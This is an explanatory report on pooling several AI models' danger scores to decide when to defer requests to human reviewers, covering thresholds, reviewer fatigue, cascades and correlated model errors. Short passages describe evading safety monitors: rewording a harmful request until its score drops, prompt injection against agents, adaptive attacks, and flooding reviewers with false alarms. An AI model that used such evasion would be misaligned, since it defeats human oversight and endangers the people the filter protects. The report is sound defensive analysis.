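# Combining several AI models' uncertainty to decide when to hand a decision to a human

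## What the system decides, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI system that takes requests from the public has to decide whether to act on each one or hand it to a person. One way to decide is to ask several models how dangerous the request is, combine their answers into one number, and send the request to a human reviewer when the number is too high. Selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, means letting a machine decline to answer. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957.

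Companies already run broadly similar systems. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detectors, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, that flag accounts or conversations on ChatGPT. Trained staff then review the flagged material in context and dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user.

### Two requests

In a small version of such a system, five models, the *members* of an *ensemble*, read every incoming request. Each returns a *danger score* from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the request is dangerous. A fixed rule, for now a plain average, combines the five scores into one, a step called *pooling*. If the pooled score exceeds a threshold, here 0.30, the system *defers*, meaning it takes no action itself and sends the request to a human reviewer. *Abstention* is the broader term for declining to act, whether or not a human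 takes over, so a system that refuses a request and closes the conversation abstains without deferring.

A user asks which household cleaners are unsafe to mix. The members give 0.04, 0.10, 0.06, 0.35 and 0.05, which average 0.12, and the system answers. Another user asks how to fill a neighbour's flat with fumes from the same cleaners without the neighbour noticing. The members give 0.85, 0.70, 0.15, 0.90 and 0.60, which average 0.64, and the request goes to a reviewer. On its own, the member that gave 0.35 would have wrongly deferred the safety question, and the member that gave 0.15 would have wrongly let the system answer the second request.

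The scores don't determine the threshold of 0.30, so someone has to choose it. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, written with Hamel Husain, reports that users of the new fast, cheap classification models often keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. Even a good score can lead to wrong decisions. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, a commissioned test of the commercial text-safety service Tuteliq Detect on synthetic messages, found that the service's risk score perfectly separated harmful from harmless gambling messages, but its recommended action still missed 14.4% of the harmful ones.

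### Two errors and a base rate

The system can fail by acting on a dangerous request (a missed danger) or by deferring a harmless one (a false alarm). Suppose 10,000 requests arrive, 10 of which are dangerous, and the system defers 9 of the dangerous requests and 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Deferred to a reviewer | Handled by the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 200 | 9,790 | 9,990 |
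| Total | 209 | 9,791 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The *missed-danger rate* is the share of dangerous requests that the system does not defer: 1 in 10, or 10%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless requests that it does defer: 200 in 9,990, or 2%.
- The *deferral rate* is the share of all requests that reach a reviewer: 209 in 10,000, or 2.1%.
- The *selective risk* is the error rate among the requests that the system handles itself: 1 in 9,791, or about 0.01%.

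Selective risk is the expected loss on only the inputs the system answers. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) writes this standard definition as R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g(x) = 1], where ℓ is the loss, f(x) is the prediction, y is the true answer, and the selector g equals 1 when the system answers. The selective prediction literature calls the share of inputs answered "coverage", but in conformal prediction coverage is how often a set of predicted answers contains the true one. The term is best kept for the conformal meaning.

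Selective risk looks low for any system when the danger is rare. If the five members were switched off and every request went straight through, selective risk would still be low, at 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%, but the missed-danger rate would rise from 10% to 100%. A system that deferred everything would have a missed-danger rate of zero but would overwhelm its reviewers. Each of these rates can look good for a bad reason, so they have to be read together.

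Now take the reviewer's side of the table. Of the 209 requests in the queue, 9 are dangerous. That is 4.3%, or about 22 harmless requests for every dangerous one, from a system that catches nine dangers in ten and leaves 98% of harmless users alone. The cause is the *base rate*, the share of dangerous requests in the whole traffic. Write π for the base rate, s for the share of dangerous requests deferred and q for the false-alarm rate. The share of deferred requests that are dangerous, called *precision*, is then

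precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)q).

With π = 0.001, s = 0.9 and q = 0.02, this gives 0.043. When π is small, the harmless term dominates the denominator even if q is small too. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, states the consequence in terms of the ratio s/q. For a flag to be right half the time, s/q has to reach (1 − π)/π, which here is 999. In the example it is 45. To reach 999 with s still at 0.9, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.09%, which means flagging only nine of every 9,990 harmless requests.

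A system with a precision of 4% can still be useful. A reviewer who read 209 requests picked at random would expect to find 0.2 dangerous ones, so dangerous requests are about 43 times as common in the queue as in the overall traffic. But someone has to read the whole queue. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) lists the problems false positives cause, including overloaded staff and alarm fatigue, in which people start to ignore real alerts. The queue can also grow too long for the staff to handle. That happened to the handful of people who read disturbing ChatGPT messages for OpenAI, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

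The example's base rate has a realistic order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The example assumes better detection than some real systems achieve. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) presents a moderation model and, in its developers' own test, sets every model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. The new model then catches 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best catches 66.1%. With 78.6% and 5% in the table, only about 1.5% of deferred requests are dangerous. Tuteliq Detect did better in Tuzhykov's test, flagging 88.6% of harmful English messages and 1.3% of harmless ones, but the test used synthetic text.

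Published test results tend to hide this, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of dangerous cases than real traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-attack 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

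The rates above also can't be worked out from a count alone. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for its figure. Working out the rates would also require the number of conversations screened and an estimate of how many were dangerous.

### Uncertainty in the request and uncertainty in the models

A user asks how long a person can survive in a locked car in summer. A worried parent might ask this, but so might someone planning to hurt a person. Because the wording fits both, even a perfectly competent model could put the probability of danger at 0.5. Uncertainty that lies in the input itself is called *aleatoric*, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) glosses as "relating to chance". The standard example, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also uses, is a fair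 coin, for which no amount of training data can justify a forecast of heads above 50%.

Another user writes in a regional slang that hardly appears in the training data. Any local reader would understand the message immediately, so the uncertainty comes from what the models have not learned. This is called *epistemic* ("relating to knowledge") uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the similar example of a model trained mostly on English processing text in a language with little training data, where more multilingual data would help.

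A single model's confidence score does not separate missing knowledge from ambiguity in the question. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains that a model that lacks the answer tends to spread its probability over the options, but a model that has the answer may also give varied responses because the question is ambiguous. A score of 0.5 could come from either. Worse, the model may not spread its probability at all. Rabanser notes that the usual confidence score, the highest probability a model gives to any answer, is overconfident on ambiguous, hard or unrecognisable inputs. The score is a product of the same training that left the gaps, and nothing forces it towards 0.5 on inputs the training data did not cover.

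Several members can help separate the two cases. On the locked car they might give 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. On the slang they might give 0.05, 0.90, 0.20, 0.95 and 0.40, because each fills the gap differently. Both sets average 0.5, so only the scatter distinguishes them. This works to the extent that the members differ, since five models trained on much the same text may share a gap and agree on a wrong answer.

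Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between the two kinds. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, survives any quantity of data of the kind seen in use, and yet disappears after a single observation of a different kind. The common shorthand that more data removes epistemic uncertainty and leaves aleatoric uncertainty alone therefore cannot be right in general. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) concludes that uncertainty is reducible only with respect to a stated resource. This affects whether handing a decision to a human helps. The locked-car question is irreducible for members that see only its text, and a reviewer who sees only that text has little to add, but one who can open the rest of the conversation may settle it in seconds.

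Even then, the reviewer's verdict can be wrong. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable. Some of the "dangerous" and "harmless" labels in any real version of the table would depend on who assigned them.

### Calibration, exchangeability, shift and attack

A member is *calibrated* if its scores match frequencies, so that, for example, one in five of the requests it scores 0.2 turns out to be dangerous. A member calibrated on one stream of requests may not be calibrated on another. If it is calibrated on a test set where half the requests are dangerous, a score of 0.9 there means odds of nine to one that a request is dangerous. In the traffic in the table, where harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, the same score means a probability of about 0.9%, if nothing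 else has changed. Engineers can correct this by rescaling the scores, but a rescaling that preserves their order cannot make a single member better at ranking dangerous requests above harmless ones. The related term *calibration set* refers to labelled examples that the builders hold back to set the threshold.

*Exchangeability* is the assumption that lets us apply what we learn from those examples to future requests. For instance, 500 labelled requests and the next live one are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, so that the new request could just as well have been any of the 500. Requests drawn at random from the same week's traffic meet this condition, but the assumption fails if the calibration set comes from office workers in term time and the live requests come from teenagers in the holidays.

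The move from office workers to teenagers is a *distribution shift*, a change in the kind of inputs between calibration and use. Such a shift can severely degrade performance. Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors on a benchmark of agent records. One reached an AUROC of 0.996 when trained on the same benchmark, but none ranked the records better than chance when trained on a different one. Tuzhykov saw a milder drop. The service flagged 93.6% of harmful messages written by one AI model and 67.9% of those written by a model from outside the main set, although the lower figure is based on only 28 harmful messages.

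An *adversarial input* is one built to make the system fail. The user who wanted to poison a neighbour might ask instead for a realistic scene in a crime novel, and keep rewording the request until the average drops below 0.30. In the agent setting, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email that the agent will read. Shift is unintentional, but an attacker searches for exactly the inputs on which the members fail, so a low error rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attack. An *adaptive attack* also uses knowledge of the defence itself. Only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit by Abbasi and colleagues tested against adaptive attacks.

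### Trimming, conformal methods and disagreement

Three families of technique recur in work on such systems. They do different jobs, though people sometimes compare them as rivals. Trimming is a way of pooling that drops some of the members' scores before averaging, most often the highest and the lowest, to limit the effect of one odd member. *Disagreement* measures how far the members' outputs differ on one input, which is information that the average discards, as the slang example showed. A *conformal method* takes whatever danger score the builders already have and uses a calibration set to choose a threshold with an error guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the guarantee of one such method needs no distributional assumption beyond exchangeability.

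One system can use all three by trimming the scores, adding a term for disagreement and setting the threshold on the result conformally. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the conformal guarantee holds for any score, even random noise, but that the quality of the score decides whether the output is useful. If the five members returned random numbers, a threshold could still catch nine in ten dangerous requests, but only by deferring about nine in ten requests of every kind, or about 9,000 of the 10,000.

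## Setting the target from costs and reviewer capacity

The running example defers any request with a pooled score above 0.30, but this report has not yet justified that threshold. The cost of a review and the cost of a missed danger are enough to derive one.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a missed danger costs 10, and a harmless request that the system answers costs nothing. Let p be the probability that a request is dangerous. If the system acts, the expected cost is 10p. If it defers to a reviewer who never errs, the cost is 1, whatever p is. Deferring is cheaper when

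10p > 1, that is, when p > 0.10.

This is Chow's rule, adapted to errors of unequal cost. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), gives the original version, in which every wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs λ, which is less than one half. The system should decline when the probability of its best answer is below 1 − λ. The threshold depends on the costs, not on the model, so a given threshold implies a ratio between them. A threshold of 0.30 is right if a missed danger is 3.3 times as costly as a review. Saha found that many users keep the default of 0.50, which is right if a missed danger is only twice as costly.

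Real reviewers make mistakes. If this one misses a fifth of the dangers, deferring costs 1 for the review plus an expected 10 × 0.2 × p for the misses, so the system should defer when

10p > 1 + 2p, that is, when p > 0.125.

A request should go to a reviewer when its probability of danger exceeds r / (C(1 − m)), where r is the review cost, C is the cost of a missed danger and m is the reviewer's miss rate. This threshold rises with m, so a worse reviewer should get fewer requests. When r is a tenth of C, the threshold is 0.20 at a miss rate of one half and reaches 1 at nine tenths, where no request is worth deferring. The question about household cleaners had a pooled score of 0.12. If that score is a true probability, the question should go to a perfect reviewer (threshold 0.10) but not to one who misses a fifth of dangers (threshold 0.125).

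The p in these formulas must be the probability in live traffic, where dangerous requests are rare. If 10 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, calibrated probabilities add up to about 10, so at most 80 requests can exceed 0.125. The queue in the earlier table held 209 requests, 9 of them dangerous. A reviewer who misses a fifth of those 9 catches 7.2 on average, which saves 72 units but takes 209 units of reviewing. That queue is worth reviewing only if a missed danger costs at least 29 times as much as a review, which is surely true of a poisoning but may not be true of a rude message.

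### Deferring where the reviewer does better

Chow's rule assumes that deferring costs the same for every input, but reviewers are better at some requests than at others. *Learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, generalizes the rule to account for these differences. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally serious and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer an input whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about it.

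The two rules can rank requests differently. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on the question about surviving in a locked car, and a reviewer who sees only the text is right 52% of the time. Suppose also that the model is right 80% of the time on a message in regional slang, and a local reviewer is right 99% of the time. Deferring the slang message improves accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with 2 for the car question, even though the model is less certain about the car question.

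Mozannar and Sontag show that deferring to whichever of the model and the reviewer has the higher estimated confidence can fail if the model was trained separately and is too simple to learn everything. In their example, the data fall into two groups, the model can only separate classes with a straight line, and the reviewer is perfect on the larger group. A model trained on all the data tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If it learned together with the deferral rule, it could leave the larger group to the reviewer and do well on the smaller one. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the model's possible answers and, during training, rewards that answer on examples the reviewer got right.

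A company that buys its five members ready-made cannot retrain them this way. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao's 2025 doctoral thesis, also covers a two-stage version that keeps the predictor fixed and trains only a second function, which assigns each input to the most suitable expert. The experts can be people or larger models, and their costs can vary with the input. Mao proves that when training brings the objective close to its best value, the actual cost of deferral also gets close to its best value.

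Both approaches need records of what reviewers decided on requests whose true status is known. These records are scarce when danger is rare. In the example, the queue receives nine dangerous requests a day, or about 270 a month, and these have to cover every kind of danger and every reviewer.

### A fixed number of reviews

If reviewers can read 200 requests a day and 10,000 arrive, the deferral rate can't exceed 2%, even if the costs would justify a higher one. In practice, review capacity can be far smaller relative to volume. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

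If the loss from a missed danger were 10, the limit of 200 would not matter, because at most 80 requests could qualify. If that loss rises to 100, the threshold for the same reviewer falls to 1 / (100 × 0.8) = 0.0125. Suppose 400 requests exceed it, twice the limit. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) prove in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* that the best policy is to rank inputs by the model's expected loss minus the human's, then defer those with the largest differences until the capacity runs out.

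If the reviewer misses a fifth of every kind of danger, the difference is 80p, and the system defers the 200 requests with the highest probabilities. Suppose the last of them has p = 0.02. The working threshold is then 0.02 instead of 0.0125, and one more review would save about 1.6 units at a cost of 1. The company should therefore hire more reviewers if it can get them at close to the current price.

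The order changes when the miss rate varies between kinds of request. If reviewers miss three in four dangerous requests of one kind, a request of that kind with p = 0.05 has a difference of 100 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25. If they miss only one in ten of another kind, a request of that kind with p = 0.03 has a difference of 100 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 2.7. The second request gets a reviewer and the first does not, although the first is more likely to be dangerous.

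Automatic refusal can also free up reviewer capacity. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice in content moderation, where the system removes posts above an upper threshold, keeps posts below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. Suppose that in the example, wrongly refusing a harmless user costs 5. Refusing then costs 5(1 − p) and deferring costs 1 + 20p, so refusing has the lower cost when p is above 0.16. The system abstains on those requests by refusing them, which takes no reviewer time.

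A daily quota is still crude, because the number of requests and available reviewers changes during the day. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewer capacity in quiet hours and cause long delays in busy ones. Their rule sends a post to human review only if the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the harm of delaying other posts. It estimates that harm from the number of similar posts already waiting.

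Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best threshold for a language model that defers to a queue of experts who are always right. The cost of a deferral is the cost of the review plus the expected extra waiting it causes later. In the earlier example, where a missed danger costs 10 and the reviewer is perfect, the threshold is 0.10 when no one is waiting. It rises to 0.30 if a backlog adds 2 units of delay to the cost of each deferral. In one test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each deferral before the next round, but made a large difference when they were slower.

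The same paper describes a problem with adjusting thresholds during use. The system learns whether the model was right only on inputs it defers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on some kind of request, it stops deferring those requests and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system defers more until it has enough labels.

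### Reviewers who tire

The miss rate is also unlikely to stay at one fifth all day. If it reaches one half by the end of a shift, the threshold for a missed danger costing 10 should rise from 0.125 to 0.20.

There is some evidence that reviewers' performance can decline over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also reports that nine people in an image-labelling dataset had passed its attention checks, but their accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine cases are not enough to tell how common such drops are.

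*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands or editing files. The reviews came from 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. The paper reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined. The rise in approval alone could also mean that the code improved or that reviewers learned which agents to trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about coding agents. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, and some users had chosen this to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

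If reviewers get worse as the queue grows, deferring more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 agent actions, mostly hard or deceptive ones, that Turan labelled by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Three language models simulated reviewers and labelled the same actions. One was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

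Turan then models fatigue by assuming that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to some number of reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. A language model scores the actions, and the system defers those that score above a threshold to the reviewer.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest deferral rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if all are deferred |
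|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, deferring everything is worse than deferring a middle share. But as Turan says, this follows from the assumed curve, and no human reviewer took part. The rates of 64% to 72% also don't apply to ordinary traffic, because 83 of the 125 actions in this set (66%) needed approval or were forbidden, whereas in the running example one request in a thousand is dangerous. In ordinary traffic too, a needless deferral uses up attention that a dangerous request may need later, so anyone who can provoke needless deferrals can exhaust the reviewers on purpose.

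One response is to make the deferral rule depend on the reviewer's current state. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a system that tracks how many cases a person has handled and stays within a set workload. Their simulated expert improves while warming up, then tires, and the cycle restarts in the next session. Mou and colleagues' system learns from sequences of an expert's past answers instead of using a prescribed performance curve. During use, it also tracks whether the expert's answers on recent deferred cases were right, and sends the expert more cases when they are doing well and fewer when they are not.

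Mou and colleagues tested this on image classification with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. It beat a rule that ignored time by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. When they replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance with 200 answers per person. Most of the improvement came from learning when each annotator's accuracy usually declined. Removing live feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points, so a simple schedule based on hours worked might capture much of the benefit. However, when the reviewer tires, the model decides more cases alone, including some it gets wrong. And because feedback comes only from deferred cases, a system that has nearly stopped deferring can't detect that the reviewer has recovered.

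### Deferring before a step that can't be undone

So far each request has needed one decision, but an agent takes many steps, and it may be too late to defer by the time something looks wrong. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong recipient, which is not. Two agents that make these mistakes may be equally likely to fail, but a person can help only the one that opened the wrong file.

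The decision to hand over should depend on *intervention advantage*, the survey's term for the expected outcome if someone steps in now minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. For example, an agent is about to send an email that has a 20% chance of causing harm worth 10 units, and a review costs 1 unit. Before the email is sent, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful emails saves an expected 0.2 × 10 × 0.8 = 1.6 units, or 0.6 after the cost of the review. If a correction after sending can undo only 30% of the harm, the same review then saves 0.48 units, which is less than it costs. A threshold on risk alone would treat both cases the same, because the risk is 20% in each.

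Waiting to hand over a decision can be useful because each step may reveal whether the agent needs help. Lin and colleagues describe the choice of when to hand over as an optimal-stopping problem, a trade-off between gathering more evidence and risking an irreversible step. A good uncertainty score for an agent therefore has to be accurate and rise before such a step.

Small risks also build up in long tasks. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 1% chance of causing harm if none has occurred before. Each step is well below a threshold of 0.125, but the chance of harm somewhere in the task is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If harm costs 10 units, reviewing one step saves 0.08 units. Reviewing the whole plan at the start would save about 1.5 units, if the reviewer could judge a plan as well as a single step. The multiplication is valid only because each 1% is conditional on no harm in the earlier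 steps. Lin and colleagues use a coin-flip example to show that multiplying separate success rates can give a badly wrong result when the steps depend on each other.

Designers often sort actions before the agent runs them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. The person must also understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Thirty-one of its 290 reports involved uninformative prompts. When prompts are uninformative, the reviewer's miss rate may be so high that deferring achieves little, even at the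 right moment.

### From a small model to a large one to a person

All five members run on every request, which takes a lot of compute if they are large models. A *cascade* runs its models in sequence instead, so that most inputs stop at the stage that uses the least compute.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, built a cascade of a small language model, a larger one and a human expert. The small model answers a question, and a model estimates the probability that the answer is right. A correction fitted on 100 labelled examples turns this estimate into a calibrated confidence score with its own margin of uncertainty. The system gives the answer if confidence is high and passes the question to the large model if it is low. At either stage, the question goes to the human if the margin of uncertainty is too wide.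 The system can adjust its thresholds as the human's answers come in, using an objective that adds up errors, computing cost and deferrals. A wrong answer counts ten times as much as a deferral, the same ratio as in the example.

When the large model judged the small one's answers, moving from the small model to the large one added 118% more accuracy per unit of computing than the baseline on easy science questions, and 38% more on harder ones. When the small model judged its own answers, there was no clear gain. On two sets of medical questions, neither model's judgments helped reliably. The main experiments used models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's best, so the percentages matter less than the general finding that a cascade saves money only where the confidence score separates good answers from bad ones.

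In a safety filter, the small model's mistakes are also the hardest to recover from, because no one looks again at a request it clears. Suppose the small model passes on 95% of dangerous requests, the large model passes on 95% of those, and the reviewer catches 80% of the ones that arrive. The cascade then catches 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8, or 72%, of dangerous requests. Lowering the first threshold until the small model passes on 99% raises this to 75%. This requires more computing for the large model but needn't lengthen the human queue much, provided the large model can clear the additional false alarms.

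## Choosing models that do not fail together

Adding members to an ensemble helps only if some of them catch dangers that others miss. In the request about the neighbour's flat, four higher scores made up for one member's 0.15. If all five had taken it for a question about cleaning, the average would have been low and the system would have answered. How often all the members miss the same danger depends on how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap.

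### Two members that miss the same request

Count a member as wrong on a dangerous request if its score is below the threshold. Suppose one member misses a share p₁ of dangerous requests, another misses p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, higher if they tend to fall on the same requests). The share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

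Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. They call the result *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models accept. In the running example, the false claim is that a dangerous request is harmless. The formula's first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is what correlation adds.

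For miss rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives:

| Correlation between the errors | Dangerous requests both members miss | Share of the better member's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

When one member catches what the other misses, their scores disagree, which gives the system some sign that the request needs a closer look. Even at a correlation of 0.3, about half of the better member's errors produce no such disagreement.

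Overlap in false alarms can be useful. Suppose the system defers whenever either member raises an alarm, and each member flags 2% of harmless requests. If they flag the same ones, about 200 of the 9,990 harmless requests a day go to a reviewer. If their false alarms are independent, about 396 do, nearly twice what the reviewers in the earlier example could read. The ideal pair would miss different dangerous requests but raise the same false alarms, so it makes sense to measure overlap separately on dangerous and harmless requests.

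### Nine judges worth about two

For larger ensembles, a common summary is the *effective number* of members. If k members are equally accurate and every pair has error correlation φ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of a single member's error. For n independent members it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

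With φ = 0.3, five members are worth 2.3 independent ones, and no number of members can be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The first five models were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average.

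All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of those. Accuracy was only 63.1% on the other pairs, so unanimity was still informative. But unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. A system that treats five matching low scores as near-certain proof of safety would therefore be badly overconfident.

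The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Stable methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the options made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

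Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators often disagreed too. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators gave the same answer, the effective number was still only 2.67.

### Requests that every member misses

The effective number measures how much averaging reduces errors, but not the *co-failure rate*, the share of inputs on which every member is wrong at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more members, no statistic based on pairs of members can determine this rate.

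For example, three members read the same 1,000 dangerous requests. In both cases below, each member misses 100 of them and each pair shares 30 misses, so the correlation between any two members' misses is 0.22.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by all three | 0 | 30 |
| Missed by exactly two | 90 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly one | 120 | 210 |
| Missed by none | 790 | 760 |

A system that defers when any member raises an alarm misses no requests in case A and 30 in case B. A majority vote misses 90 in case A and 30 in case B. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, so the builders can't use them to choose between the rules and need to count the joint failures.

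The co-failure rate also limits what any pooling rule can achieve. Chen points out that a system which always returns one of its members' answers cannot be right more often than 1 minus the co-failure rate. Similarly, if all five danger scores are below 0.30, so are their average, median and even maximum.

Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers competition problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that they all attempted, a co-failure rate of 0.052 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.081). Chen then predicted this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model that links errors through normally distributed hidden variables. The predicted rate was 0.021 using the average correlation and 0.023 using the full set of pairs. The observed rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction (90% interval 1.7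 to 3.4).

Chen attributes the discrepancy to a few problems that no model can solve. In the copula model, the chance that every model fails keeps falling as the pool grows, but adding models does not help with these problems. The discrepancy grew with the number of models, from nothing for pairs to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. The pairwise prediction is therefore likely to be closer for an ensemble of five, though it could be too high or too low for a particular set of models.

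Models' co-failure rate also depends on whether the question offers answer options. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed together in 130 attempts, which puts the co-failure rate below about 3%. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the same questions, every model failed on 10 of them, a rate of 12.7% (interval 6.2% to 22.0%). With options, at least one model in a large pool is likely to pick the right answer by luck. A verdict of "dangerous" or "harmless" has only two options, so luck may lower its co-failure rate too. But this isn't reliable, because Kohli's nine judges chose among three options and still all failed on 5% of the pairs.

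### Different developers, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies is an obvious way to get different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this works using published answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

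When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even after the analysis accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between them.

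Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose, even after correcting for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions anyway.

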